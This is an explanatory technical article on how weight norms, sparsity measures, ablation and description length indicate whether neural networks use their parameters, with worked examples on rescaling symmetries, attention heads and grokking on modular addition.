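# Weight norms, sparsity measures and minimum description length as descriptions of how neural networks use their parameters

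## What does it mean for a network to use a parameter?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random values and repeatedly changes each one slightly, in whichever direction makes the network's answers less wrong. Even a small language model has tens of millions of parameters. Nobody chose their values individually, and a researcher can learn almost nothing about how the network works by reading through them.

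Interpretability research studies, among other things, which of a neural network's parameters do anything, how much they do, and for what purpose. Three families of measures start from the parameter values. Weight norms add up the sizes of the weights. Sparsity measures count the weights that are zero or nearly zero and describe where they fall. Description length is the number of bits needed to specify the network. Researchers treat all three as signs of how much of a network is in use, but how far this is justified depends on what they mean by "use".

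### From weights to predictions

Most networks repeat two operations. A layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives, called activations, by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. This function is often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Each weight multiplies one activation, and the product is added to the input of one unit, or neuron, in the next layer. A weight that feeds a ReLU neuron therefore has no effect on an input where that neuron's total is negative.

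A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its training loss, the cross-entropy, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6. The 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained and took apart in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has a loss of 2.71 nats on held-out text, the same as if it gave the right token a probability of one in fifteen every time.

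That model is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the picture of transformers that most interpretability researchers now use. Each token position has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. MLP blocks, each a wide layer of neurons between two weight matrices, work on one position at a time. Every head and block takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it, so any component can influence any later one.

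A circuit is a small set of these parts, with the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define it as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. Many different subgraphs can meet this definition. They ran one discovery algorithm on one copying task in five models, varied only how common the tokens in the prompts were, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits differed in structure, but each also worked on the prompts used to find the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance.

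Superposition makes it even harder to say what a single weight is for. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". Each feature has a direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature. When a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, some directions must overlap, so a readout of one feature picks up interference from others. Superposition still works because most features are absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case, two features in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU comes close to recovering both perfectly, while a linear decoder always misses at least half the variance of each.

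*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) points out that if one feature occupies the positive half of a dimension and another the negative half, a weight of 2 on that dimension doubles both. The question of which feature the weight serves then has no single answer. The paper also describes "interference weights", which are connections between features that exist only because the features' directions overlap, and which either fail to reduce the loss or increase it.

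### Three senses of "used"

In the simplest sense, a network uses a weight if its stored value is not zero. Checking this requires no data, but the test is uninformative for an ordinary network because training rarely makes a weight exactly zero, so almost every weight counts as used.

Causal use is a stronger condition: changing the value changes the network's output on some input.

A parameter has greater informational use when more digits of its value are needed to keep the loss low. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) controlled the information in a weight by adding random noise to it during training; a weight that tolerates a lot of noise holds little information. *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber) later gave each weight its own tolerance, which is the most it can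 shift before the error passes a set limit when all the other weights also shift within their tolerances.

A network with two weights is enough to pull these senses apart. Let

y = ReLU(w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂), with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5,

and suppose that x₂ is 0 on every input in the data. By any norm, the second weight is most of this network. It supplies 5 of the 6 units of the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) and 25 of the 26 units of the squared L2 norm (the sum of squares). Delete w₁ and the L2 norm hardly moves, from 5.10 to 5. But 5 times 0 is 0. Set w₂ to 0, or to −400, and y stays the same on every input in the data, whereas without w₁ the output is always 0. The larger weight is there in storage and has no causal use.

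w₂ has no informational use either. Suppose x₁ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and we tolerate an average squared change in y of 0.001. Then w₁ can lie anywhere from about 0.92 to 1.08. If weights range from −8 to 8, specifying an interval that narrow takes about 7 bits. Specifying w₂ takes none, because any value in the range will do.

Causal and informational use often go together like this, but they can differ. Suppose that x₂ always equals x₁ instead. Deleting either weight now changes the output, so both have causal use. But only their sum matters (1 and 5 give the same function as 3 and 3, or 106 and −100), so the pair holds one number's worth of information. Now suppose there is also a third weight, w₃ = 0, on an input x₃ that varies as much as x₁ does. Deleting w₃ changes nothing because it is already zero, but moving it to 2 ruins the output, and specifying that it is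 0 takes about as many bits as specifying w₁. A network may have had to learn that a weight should be zero, and a test that only deletes weights will miss this.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out the general case in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. If the activations entering a layer obey a fixed linear relation across the whole data set (for example, x₂ = 0 or x₂ = x₁), each unit in the next layer gains one direction in which its incoming weights can change without affecting the output. The effective parameter count is the nominal number of parameters minus the number of these free directions. For the original two-weight network, the effective count is one. Activations in real networks never obey such relations exactly, so the directions are only approximately free.

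The weight w₂ = 5 is unused only on this data. If x₂ takes the value 1 after deployment, this weight will dominate the output. Most training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The loss on this data doesn't depend on w₂, so decay pulls it towards zero. At a shrinkage of 0.01% per step, w₂ would halve about every 6,900 steps and eventually add almost nothing to the norm.

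Trained language models nevertheless contain large weights that have almost no effect. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, multiplied out the matrices of a one-layer transformer to get one "virtual" weight for each pair of current token and predicted next token. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Unlike x₂, the token "IN" does occur, but the weight has little effect because other paths through the network reliably outweigh it. Its effect on the predictions is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from the same token, and it makes the predictions worse.

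### Ablation, and how to score it

To establish causal use, a researcher has to intervene, usually by removing a part of the network to see what changes. This is called ablation. Zero ablation sets the part to 0, which for a single weight means cutting one connection. Mean ablation replaces the output of a head, neuron or block with its average over a reference set of inputs.

The choice between zero and mean ablation can change the conclusion. Suppose that x₁ in the two-weight network is always 3. Zero ablation of x₁ takes y from 3 to 0, and mean ablation leaves it at 3. Both results are correct, since the first shows that the output depends on x₁ being there, and the second shows that x₁ gives the network no information about which input it has received. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes what varies across the reference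 set and keeps what is constant, while zero is an arbitrary point that can push a model far from its normal operation. In a transformer, this disruption spreads because every later component takes its input from the same residual stream. For this reason, the experiments in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) needed more components to maintain performance under zero ablation. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits across six tasks and reached the same conclusions with both methods.

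There are two common ways to score the damage. One is the change in cross-entropy, which needs the correct answers and can go either way: if the loss falls when a part goes, the part was doing harm. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original network's predictions p and the ablated network's predictions q,

D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q),

summed over all possible next tokens. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, set out how the two connect. KL divergence is the cross-entropy of q against p minus the entropy of p, or in other words the extra cost of predicting with q when p is the truth. In an ablation experiment the original network plays the part of the truth, so the score needs no correct answers and is never negative.

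An ablation can change a network's predictions without changing its loss. Suppose a network gives the right next token a probability of 0.5 in each of two contexts, where only two tokens are possible, and an ablation changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.417. The improvement in one context cancels the decline in the other, so the average cross-entropy does not change, but the KL divergence between the original and ablated predictions averages about 0.017 nats. Turner and colleagues define a weight's "effectiveness" as how far it moves the predictions, which they estimate with an approximation to the KL divergence. They define its "helpfulness" as how much the loss rises without it.

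Testing weights one at a time is simple but slow. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ran each model on the same text intact and with one weight set to zero, and recorded the KL divergence at every token and the overall change in cross-entropy. The changes ranged from above 10⁻³ nats to below 10⁻⁶, where measurement noise dominates. Causal use is therefore a matter of degree, and classifying a weight as used or unused requires choosing a threshold. The procedure shows when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

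Removing parts one at a time can also mislead because parts interact. If two parts push the output in opposite directions, deleting either one may change the output even though deleting both does not. When one part backs up another, each looks unnecessary until both are gone. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, under which a part is unused on an input only if it can be ablated, wholly or partly, in any combination with the other unused parts without substantially changing the output. They split their model's weight matrices into simple pieces and estimated that about 205 of the 9,972 active ones, or 2.1%, were in use at a typical token position. They could not test every combination, and a long enough search did find combinations of supposedly unused pieces whose ablation wrecked the output.

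A drop in performance after ablation needs a comparison, because removing any large part of a network hurts it. Li and Subramani compared ablating each circuit with ablating a random selection of the same size and the same mix of heads and blocks. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage. But when the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP blocks, ablating one task's circuit hurt another task about as much as ablating that other task's own circuit. These components had a causal effect on performance, but the experiment could not show that they served the task in question specifically.

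Ablation also takes a lot of compute, which is much of the appeal of measures that need only the weights. In the two-weight network, however, any quantity computed from w₁ and w₂ alone is the same whether x₂ is always 0 or varies as much as x₁, so it cannot distinguish a weight that does nothing from one that dominates the output. Several of the measures below also use data or the loss, which takes more compute.

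| Measure | What it gives | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| L1 and L2 norms | Total size of the weights | Weights alone |
| L0, near-zero fraction, structured sparsity | Number of nonzero weights, share close to zero, and whether whole units are zero | Weights alone, plus a threshold for "close to zero" |
| Saliency | Estimated rise in the loss if one weight goes | Weights, data and loss |
| Description length | Bits needed to write the network down | Weights and an agreed code; also data, when the count includes the bits for the data |
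| Tolerance to compression | How far the weights can be compressed before the loss rises by a set amount | Weights, data and loss |
| Local learning coefficient | How fast the region of nearby, almost equally good weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens | Weights, data and loss |
| Parameter components | Vectors that add up to the weights, with few needed on any one input | Weights, data and the network's own outputs |

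## What do L1 and L2 norms measure, and when do they change while the function stays the same?

A norm measures the size of a weight matrix as a single number. The L1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values, and the L2 norm (called the Frobenius norm for a matrix) is the square root of the sum of their squares. Neither depends on where the entries are in the matrix. Let A have rows (3, 4) and (0, 0), and let B have rows (3, 0) and (0, 4). Both have L1 norm 7 and L2 norm 5, but if each row holds one neuron's incoming weights, A connects both inputs to one neuron, while B connects each input to a different neuron.

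The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. It is 5 for A, which turns the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) into (5, 0), and 4 for B. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. It counts a matrix's independent directions, with those that stretch vectors less counting for less. A has stable rank 1 and B has 25/16, or about 1.56. If B's two nonzero entries were equal, its stable rank would be 2.

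### Why an L1 penalty produces zeros

Researchers often add a norm to the loss so that training trades accuracy against the size of the weights. For a single weight w, the L1 penalty λ|w| has slope λ or −λ, however small w gets. The L2 penalty (λ/2)w² has slope λw, which shrinks as w does. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has no effect on the loss, the learning rate is 0.1 and λ = 0.1. Under L1, the weight loses 0.01 per step and reaches zero after 50 steps. Under L2, it loses 1% of its value per step, so it is 0.30 after 50 steps and 0.003 after 500, and never reaches zero.

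Suppose the loss is ½(w − t)², so that t is the best value of the weight without a penalty. The L1 penalty moves the optimum from t towards zero by λ, stopping at zero if it gets there, which is called soft thresholding. The L2 penalty moves the optimum to t/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, a target of 2 becomes 1.9 under L1 and 1.82 under L2, while a target of 0.05 becomes exactly 0 under L1 and 0.045 under L2.

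Ordinary gradient steps with an L1 penalty overshoot zero and jitter around it, so algorithms that need exact zeros apply the soft threshold as a separate step. With exponents below 1, gradient steps are even less stable because the slope of the penalty grows without limit as a weight nears zero. The decay step in *Decoupled Weight Decay for Any p Norm* (2024) avoids this instability, and for any exponent below 2, a weight that reaches zero under it stays there.

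L2 penalties also give the best reason to treat a weight's size as a sign that the network uses it. When training converges, the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel, so each weight w equals −1/λ times the slope of the loss with respect to w. A weight therefore stays large only if making it larger would reduce the loss further. Otherwise it decays toward zero, as w₂ would in the two-weight network.

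### Weight decay under Adam and AdamW

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty for plain gradient descent but not for Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If the penalty is part of the gradient, Adam divides it too, so the penalty shrinks weights with large gradients less.

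For example, suppose two weights both equal 1.0, their gradients are typically 10 and 1, the learning rate is 0.001 and λ = 0.01. With Adam, the L2 penalty shrinks the first weight by about 0.000001 per step and the second by about 0.00001. AdamW, the variant that Loshchilov and Hutter proposed, does not divide the decay by the typical gradient size, so it shrinks both by 0.00001. They proved that no L2 coefficient makes an optimiser like Adam reproduce this. If Adam's divisors stayed fixed, AdamW would be minimising a weighted L2 penalty, in which a weight with ten times the typical gradient has ten times the penalty for the same squared value.

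*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical AdamW weight decay coefficient for language models. At a learning rate of 0.001, this decay shrinks each weight by 0.01% per step. Two networks trained with the same weight decay coefficient can end up with different norms only because one used Adam and the other AdamW.

### Rescaling a neuron

Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weights (3, 4) and an outgoing weight of 0.5. Because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c, we can multiply the incoming weights (and any bias) by c and divide the outgoing weight by c without changing the output on any input. The table compares the original neuron with two rescaled copies.

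| | Original | c ≈ 0.316 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights; outgoing weight | (3, 4); 0.5 | (0.95, 1.26); 1.58 | (30, 40); 0.05 |
| Squared L2 norm | 25.25 | 5.00 | 2,500.00 |
| L1 norm | 7.50 | 3.79 | 70.05 |
| Output at input (1, 1) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Change in that output when the first weight is set to 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Change in that output when 0.1 is added to the outgoing weight | +0.70 | +0.22 | +7.00 |

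Zero ablation gives the same result in all three columns, but the squared norm differs by a factor of 500 between the second and the third. Each neuron's c can be chosen separately, so a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons has 1,000 such choices.

Rescaling can change how many neurons a weight penalty removes. Kulick, Petrosyan and Tang (2026), in *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers*, trained small ReLU networks to tell two interlocking spirals apart, then made rescaled copies with values of c that spanned a factor of a thousand. They pruned every copy with the same penalty on the size of each neuron's incoming weights. The average share of neurons removed ranged from 23.1% to 62.2%, although all the copies computed the same function before pruning. Their method first scales each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and moves the scale into the outgoing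 weights, which kept the share between 49.4% and 49.9%.

The same symmetry had earlier undermined a popular explanation of why neural networks perform well on new data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had argued for flat minima, wide regions of parameter space where the error hardly changes, because they take fewer bits to specify. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out that rescaling changes flatness without changing the function. Going from the first column of the table to the second makes the loss ten times as curved along the incoming weights and a tenth as curved along the outgoing one. An extreme enough c can make any minimum with some curvature as sharp as we like. If flatness is defined by volume instead, every minimum is infinitely flat, because the low-error region around it extends along all its rescaled copies.

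Dinh and colleagues did not dispute that the flat minima found by ordinary training tend to generalise better, but they argued that flatness can't explain this unless the parametrisation is specified. Later work has looked for measures that rescaling doesn't change, with mixed results. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several such measures on modern networks and found multiple cases where sharper minima did better on data unlike the training set. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves links between generalisation and a flatness defined after the symmetries have been removed.

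### The smallest norm for the same neuron

Rescaling can make a neuron's norm as large as we like, but not as small. Let a be the L2 norm of the incoming weights and b that of the outgoing weights. After rescaling, the squared norm of the whole neuron is

c²a² + b²/c² = (ca − b/c)² + 2ab.

The first term on the right is zero when c² = b/a, so the smallest possible value is 2ab. For our neuron this is 2 × 5 × 0.5 = 5, the value in the second column, where the incoming and outgoing norms are both 1.58. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PathProx*, call the general result the Neural Balance Theorem: when a network represents a function with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, every ReLU neuron has equal incoming and outgoing norms.

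Because of this floor, a small norm guarantees that the product ab is small. This product, which I will call the neuron's strength, limits how fast the neuron's contribution to the next layer can change as its input changes. A large norm doesn't show whether the strength is large or small, since the norm may come entirely from a lopsided split between incoming and outgoing weights.

The floor also turns an L2 penalty on weights into a sparsity penalty on neurons. At the best rescaling, a penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) equals λab, which is proportional to the neuron's strength just as an L1 penalty is proportional to a weight's size. In the earlier example with a target of 0.05 and λ = 0.1, an L2 penalty on a single weight left it at 0.045. If the network instead forms that weight as a product of two weights, u·v, and the penalty applies to both, the smallest penalty for a product θ is λ|θ|. This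 is an L1 penalty, so the optimum is exactly 0. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) includes this calculation for "diagonal" networks, where each input has its own pair of weights. In a neuron with many incoming and outgoing weights, the same reasoning applies to the whole neuron, which the penalty either keeps or removes.

*How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) proves that an L2 penalty on both layers of a two-layer ReLU network is equivalent to an L1 penalty on the output weights, with each neuron's incoming weights held at length 1.

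A network with one input, one output and one hidden ReLU layer computes a function whose graph is made of straight pieces. A neuron v·ReLU(wx + s) bends the graph at x₀ = −s/w, changing the slope by |vw|. If we count the bias s among the incoming weights, the neuron's strength is |vw|·√(1 + x₀²), which is the size of the bend times a factor that grows with its distance from zero. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2023) proves that the smallest norm needed to represent a function is the total of these weighted bends. Without a penalty on the biases, the factor √(1 + x₀²) disappears, so one bend of size 2 adds as much to the norm as two bends of size 1, and the smallest-norm function that fits the data may have more bends than it needs. With the penalty, the smallest-norm function that fits the data is unique and has few bends.

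These results describe the best possible solution, which training often doesn't reach. Yang and colleagues note that gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds the sparse solutions that exist. Kulick and colleagues explain that this is because the L2 penalty shrinks all weights by the same proportion and so produces exact zeros only in the limit, while soft thresholding of the outgoing weights removes neurons in finitely many steps. Weight decay may therefore have pushed a network toward using fewer neurons even if none are dead after training.

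The path norm extends the idea of strength to deep networks. It is computed by multiplying the weights along each route from an input to an output, squaring these products, adding them up and taking the square root. Our neuron has two routes, with products 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 4 × 0.5 = 2, so its path norm is 2.5, the same as its strength. Rescaling doesn't change the path norm because c and 1/c cancel along every route.

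In a layer with several neurons, the path norm is the square root of the sum of squared strengths, whereas the floor on the squared L2 norm is twice the sum of the strengths. Two neurons of strength 2.5 give a path norm of 3.54 and a floor of 10. The number of routes grows rapidly with depth, but *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) shows how to compute the sum over them in a single pass through the network. It also shows that if the network is rescaled, without changing its function, to make the largest incoming norm of any unit as small as possible, the path norm equals that norm raised to the power of the network's depth. For our neuron, with two layers of weights, this is 1.58² = 2.5.

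### When the norm sets the learning rate

Since rescaled copies of a neuron compute the same function, the data can't determine which copy training produces. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) gives a short proof that the gradient of the loss has no component along a symmetry, because the loss has zero slope in any direction that leaves it unchanged. It follows that a² − b² never changes for a ReLU neuron trained with very small steps and no weight decay. With an L2 penalty, the difference shrinks exponentially towards zero. The split between incoming and outgoing weights therefore depends on the initial values, the decay and the step size.

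How scale is split between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights affects how the network learns. Neyshabur and colleagues took networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units and unbalanced them by multiplying the incoming weights of randomly chosen units by a random factor and dividing the outgoing weights by the same factor. This left the function unchanged, but gradient descent then did far worse. Path-SGD, their optimiser based on the path norm, gave the same learning curves from both starting points.

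Normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard mean and spread, make the norm even less informative about the function. If a weight matrix feeds directly into one, multiplying the matrix by any positive number changes nothing downstream. The norm can therefore be made arbitrarily small, with no minimum like 2ab, so a tiny norm is not evidence that the layer does little.

In such a layer, the norm sets the effective learning rate, which is how far a training step turns the weights. If the weights double, the gradient halves, because it takes twice the movement to produce the same change in the loss. A gradient step is then half as long, and a step of any given length turns the doubled weights by only half the angle, so the weights turn a quarter as far. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) gives the effective learning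 rate for gradient descent as η/‖θ‖², where η is the nominal learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the L2 norm of the weights. For optimisers like Adam, whose step length hardly depends on the size of the gradient, it gives η/‖θ‖.

The gradient is also at right angles to the weights in this case, so every plain gradient step increases their squared norm by η² times the squared norm of the gradient. Weight decay reduces the norm, and the final norm reflects the balance between the two. Decay affects these layers mainly by keeping the effective learning rate up. To control that rate directly, Lyle and colleagues rescale the weights to their initial norm after each update. They used this to induce grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly starts to generalise.

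Transformers fit this description only approximately. Their normalisation layers usually act on the whole residual stream, so a block with larger output weights contributes a larger share of the stream. The approximation can still be useful. The corrected decay rule in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) treats every linear layer except the output layer as normalised, and it kept weight and gradient norms steadier than AdamW did.

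### Attention heads

An attention head decides how much one token position draws from another by multiplying a query vector by a key vector. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K produce these vectors from the residual stream, and the score for positions i and j is

(W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ.

A head's attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QᵀW_K. If both matrices have norm 1, multiplying W_Q by 10 and dividing W_K by 10 raises the sum of squares from 2 to 100.01 without changing any score. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the general form, in which a matching change to the keys can cancel any invertible change to the queries. The same holds for the value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies and where it writes it. Models that encode position by rotating queries and keys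 allow fewer of these changes, but they still allow the scaling by 10.

Applying the same rotation to queries and keys leaves their product unchanged, as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) sets out. The rotation also preserves the L2 norms, but it can change the L1 norms. For example, rotating a column (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises its L1 norm from 1 to 1.41. How sparse the matrix looks therefore depends on the choice of axes.

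Measuring the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V (output times value) avoids this problem, because their norms do not change under any of these matched transformations. Elhage and colleagues treat these products as the basic objects in a head. The smallest sum of squares for the separate query and key matrices is twice the sum of the singular values of their product, where the singular values are the factors by which the product stretches its independent directions. If the singular values are 2 and 0.5, the minimum is 5. This minimum is the counterpart of 2ab for a neuron, and it means an L2 penalty on queries and keys favours heads that use few directions.

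### What the corrected norms still miss

Removing the known symmetries does not always give the smallest norm for a function. Zhao and colleagues describe "hidden" symmetries in ReLU networks, beyond rescaling and reordering neurons. A neuron with zero incoming weight always outputs 0 whether its bias is −1 or 0, but no rescaling turns one bias into the other. In the experiments they review, deeper networks were more likely to have hidden symmetries, and wider networks were less likely to. Another approach takes the minimum norm over all networks, of any size, that compute the function. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) relates that minimum to the length of the shortest program for the same function, but nobody can determine it from a trained network.

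Strengths and path norms also don't account for interactions between neurons. Two neurons with the same incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weights of 5 and −5 each have a strength of 25, but their contributions cancel on every input.

These measures also ignore the data, so they are still large for w₂ in the two-weight network, whether we multiply it by the weights that follow it or balance it against them.

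## Does a falling weight norm show that a network has found a general solution?

Weight decay shrinks any weight that the loss gradient does not counteract, so a network's norm often keeps falling after the network has fitted its training data. Some researchers take this as a sign that a general rule is replacing memorised answers. Most of the evidence, for and against, comes from small networks trained on arithmetic.

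### Grokking on modular addition

Modular addition is addition on a clock face with p hours. If p = 97, then 50 + 60 = 110, which wraps round to 13. There are only 97² = 9,409 possible questions, so a researcher can train a network on some and test it on all the others. For *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a small network on a fifth of these questions. By step 1,000 it answered every training question correctly, but its accuracy on the rest stayed near 20% for thousands of steps. It passed 99% at step 33,000. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported such delays and gave the phenomenon its name.

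Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes after the jump in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It represents each number as a point on several circles, one for each of a few frequencies k. As the number runs from 0 to p − 1, the point goes round the circle k times. Trigonometric identities turn the points for a and b into the point for a + b, and the score of each possible answer c is roughly the sum over the frequencies of

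cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

Each term equals 1 if c is correct. A single frequency may barely separate neighbouring answers. With p = 97, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998 at k = 1 but −0.74 at k = 37, so adding a few frequencies gives the correct answer a clearly higher total than the others. This Fourier circuit formed gradually while the training loss hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only at the end, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

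Two explanations of grokking involve the weight norm. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) proposed that networks generalise in a region of moderate norm. A network that starts with large weights memorises its training data outside that region and generalises once weight decay has brought it inside. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one. The generalising circuit reaches the same loss with a smaller norm, so weight decay gradually favours it. Memorising more examples requires a larger norm, whereas a general rule requires the same norm however many examples it covers. This implies a critical amount of data below which memorising requires the smaller norm.

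Lyle and colleagues point out that the two explanations disagree about cause and effect. Liu and colleagues propose that a smaller norm makes the general solution reachable, while Varma and colleagues propose that the general solution comes first and lets the norm shrink without loss of accuracy. The norm curve could look the same in both cases.

### When the smallest norm is the right rule

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, reduces grokking to a model with two weights, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights soon reach about (0, 2), which fits the example but gives 10 for 3 + 5. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits the example equally well, so only weight decay moves the weights along this line. After a few hundred steps they reach about (1, 1), the point on the line with the smallest L2 norm. The squared norm has fallen from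 4 to 2, and the model can now add any two numbers.

Musat proves that, with squared-error loss and in the limit of very small steps and very weak weight decay, a network that has fit its data moves through the set of perfect fits in whichever direction shrinks the norm fastest. In a simulation of addition modulo 37, Musat updated only the first layer and solved for the second layer exactly at every step, which kept the training loss at zero. Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000.

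This theorem leaves open whether the perfect fit with the smallest norm is the general solution. In the two-weight model, suppose that the true rule is y = 2x₂ and the single training example is still x₁ = x₂ = 1 with the answer 2. Training passes through the same weights as it did for addition, so the norm curve is identical. But now the model has the right rule at (0, 2), and weight decay moves it to (1, 1), where it is wrong whenever x₁ and x₂ differ. Decay finds the general solution here only if that solution is the perfect fit with the smallest norm, and the curve does not show whether it is. An L1 penalty would not favor (0, 2) over (1, 1), because both have L1 norm 2.

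### Holding the norm at a chosen value

A researcher can separate cause from effect by setting the norm and seeing what changes. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Khanh, Viet and colleagues (2026) first let small networks without normalisation layers train freely on modular addition, and recorded the L2 norm when test accuracy reached 90%. For addition modulo 59, the norm was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether the networks trained on 30% or 65% of the questions. With stronger weight decay, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the time to grok sevenfold but the norm at grokking by less than 1%.

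The value is not universal. It fell from about 63 to 49 as the decay coefficient increased from 0.3 to 3, and rose from 42 at p = 29 to 67 at p = 97.

Manir and Rupa found a looser version of the same regularity. Five networks of the same width, with one run each, had a root-mean-square weight of about 0.022 when they grokked, with a spread of about 15%. A ReLU network and a network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, had the same weight decay and grokked at similar values, 0.0219 and 0.0236, but after delays of 180,000 and 54,000 steps. The two transformers among the five differed only in weight decay and grokked at 0.0254 and 0.0160, so here too the norm at grokking depended on weight decay.

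Khanh and colleagues then held the norm constant from a fixed early step onward. After each step, they multiplied all the weights by a common factor to keep the norm at ρ times its value when the unconstrained network grokked. The table gives the median number of steps to grok for p = 59 at two learning rates.

| Held norm | ρ | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
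| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at whatever norm they were held at, so 55 is not a threshold they have to cross. The time to grok grew as exp(αρ), with α about 7.5, so each extra tenth in ρ roughly doubled it. The growth slowed at about ρ = 1.3. The exponent was nearly the same for four values of p from 41 to 71. At the slower learning rate and ρ = 1.30, no network had grokked by step 20,000, and anyone who stopped the experiment there would have concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. Networks could also fail to grok at the lowest norms, as those with p = 31 did when Khanh and colleagues held them at ρ = 0.85.

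Only holding the norm in place had a large effect. After a single rescaling, the optimiser soon brought the norm back, and the time to grok stayed within about 15% of normal. Holding the norm below its natural value sped up grokking no more than stronger weight decay would have. Weaker decay may also reproduce some of the delay caused by holding the norm above that value. No free network in this comparison grokked at such a high norm, but the comparison covered only decay coefficients from 1 to 8. With a coefficient of 0.3, free networks had grokked at a norm of about 63, which is the held norm at ρ = 1.15.

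*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), an earlier theoretical paper from the same group, predicts that when a network's norm is free to fall, the delay before it generalises grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the norm after memorising and the norm of the general solution. If weight decay is too weak, the norm falls too slowly to observe grokking, and if it is too strong, the network never memorises. Manir and Rupa's sweep agrees with this. With a decay coefficient of 0.00001, their deeper networks memorised the data but did not generalise within 400,000 steps. At 0.001, all three runs generalised after about 25,000 steps, and at 0.002, none fit the training data.

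All of these are very small networks on artificial tasks, and the 2026 results are recent preprints, several of them from Khanh's group.

### Generalising without a falling norm

The norm can also rise while a network generalises. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a one-layer transformer until it had grokked addition modulo 113. They then distilled it into a second network for addition modulo 107, training that network to match the first one's output probabilities as well as the correct answers. With Adam and no weight decay, the second network's L2 norm rose throughout training, and the network generalised even from 20% of the questions.

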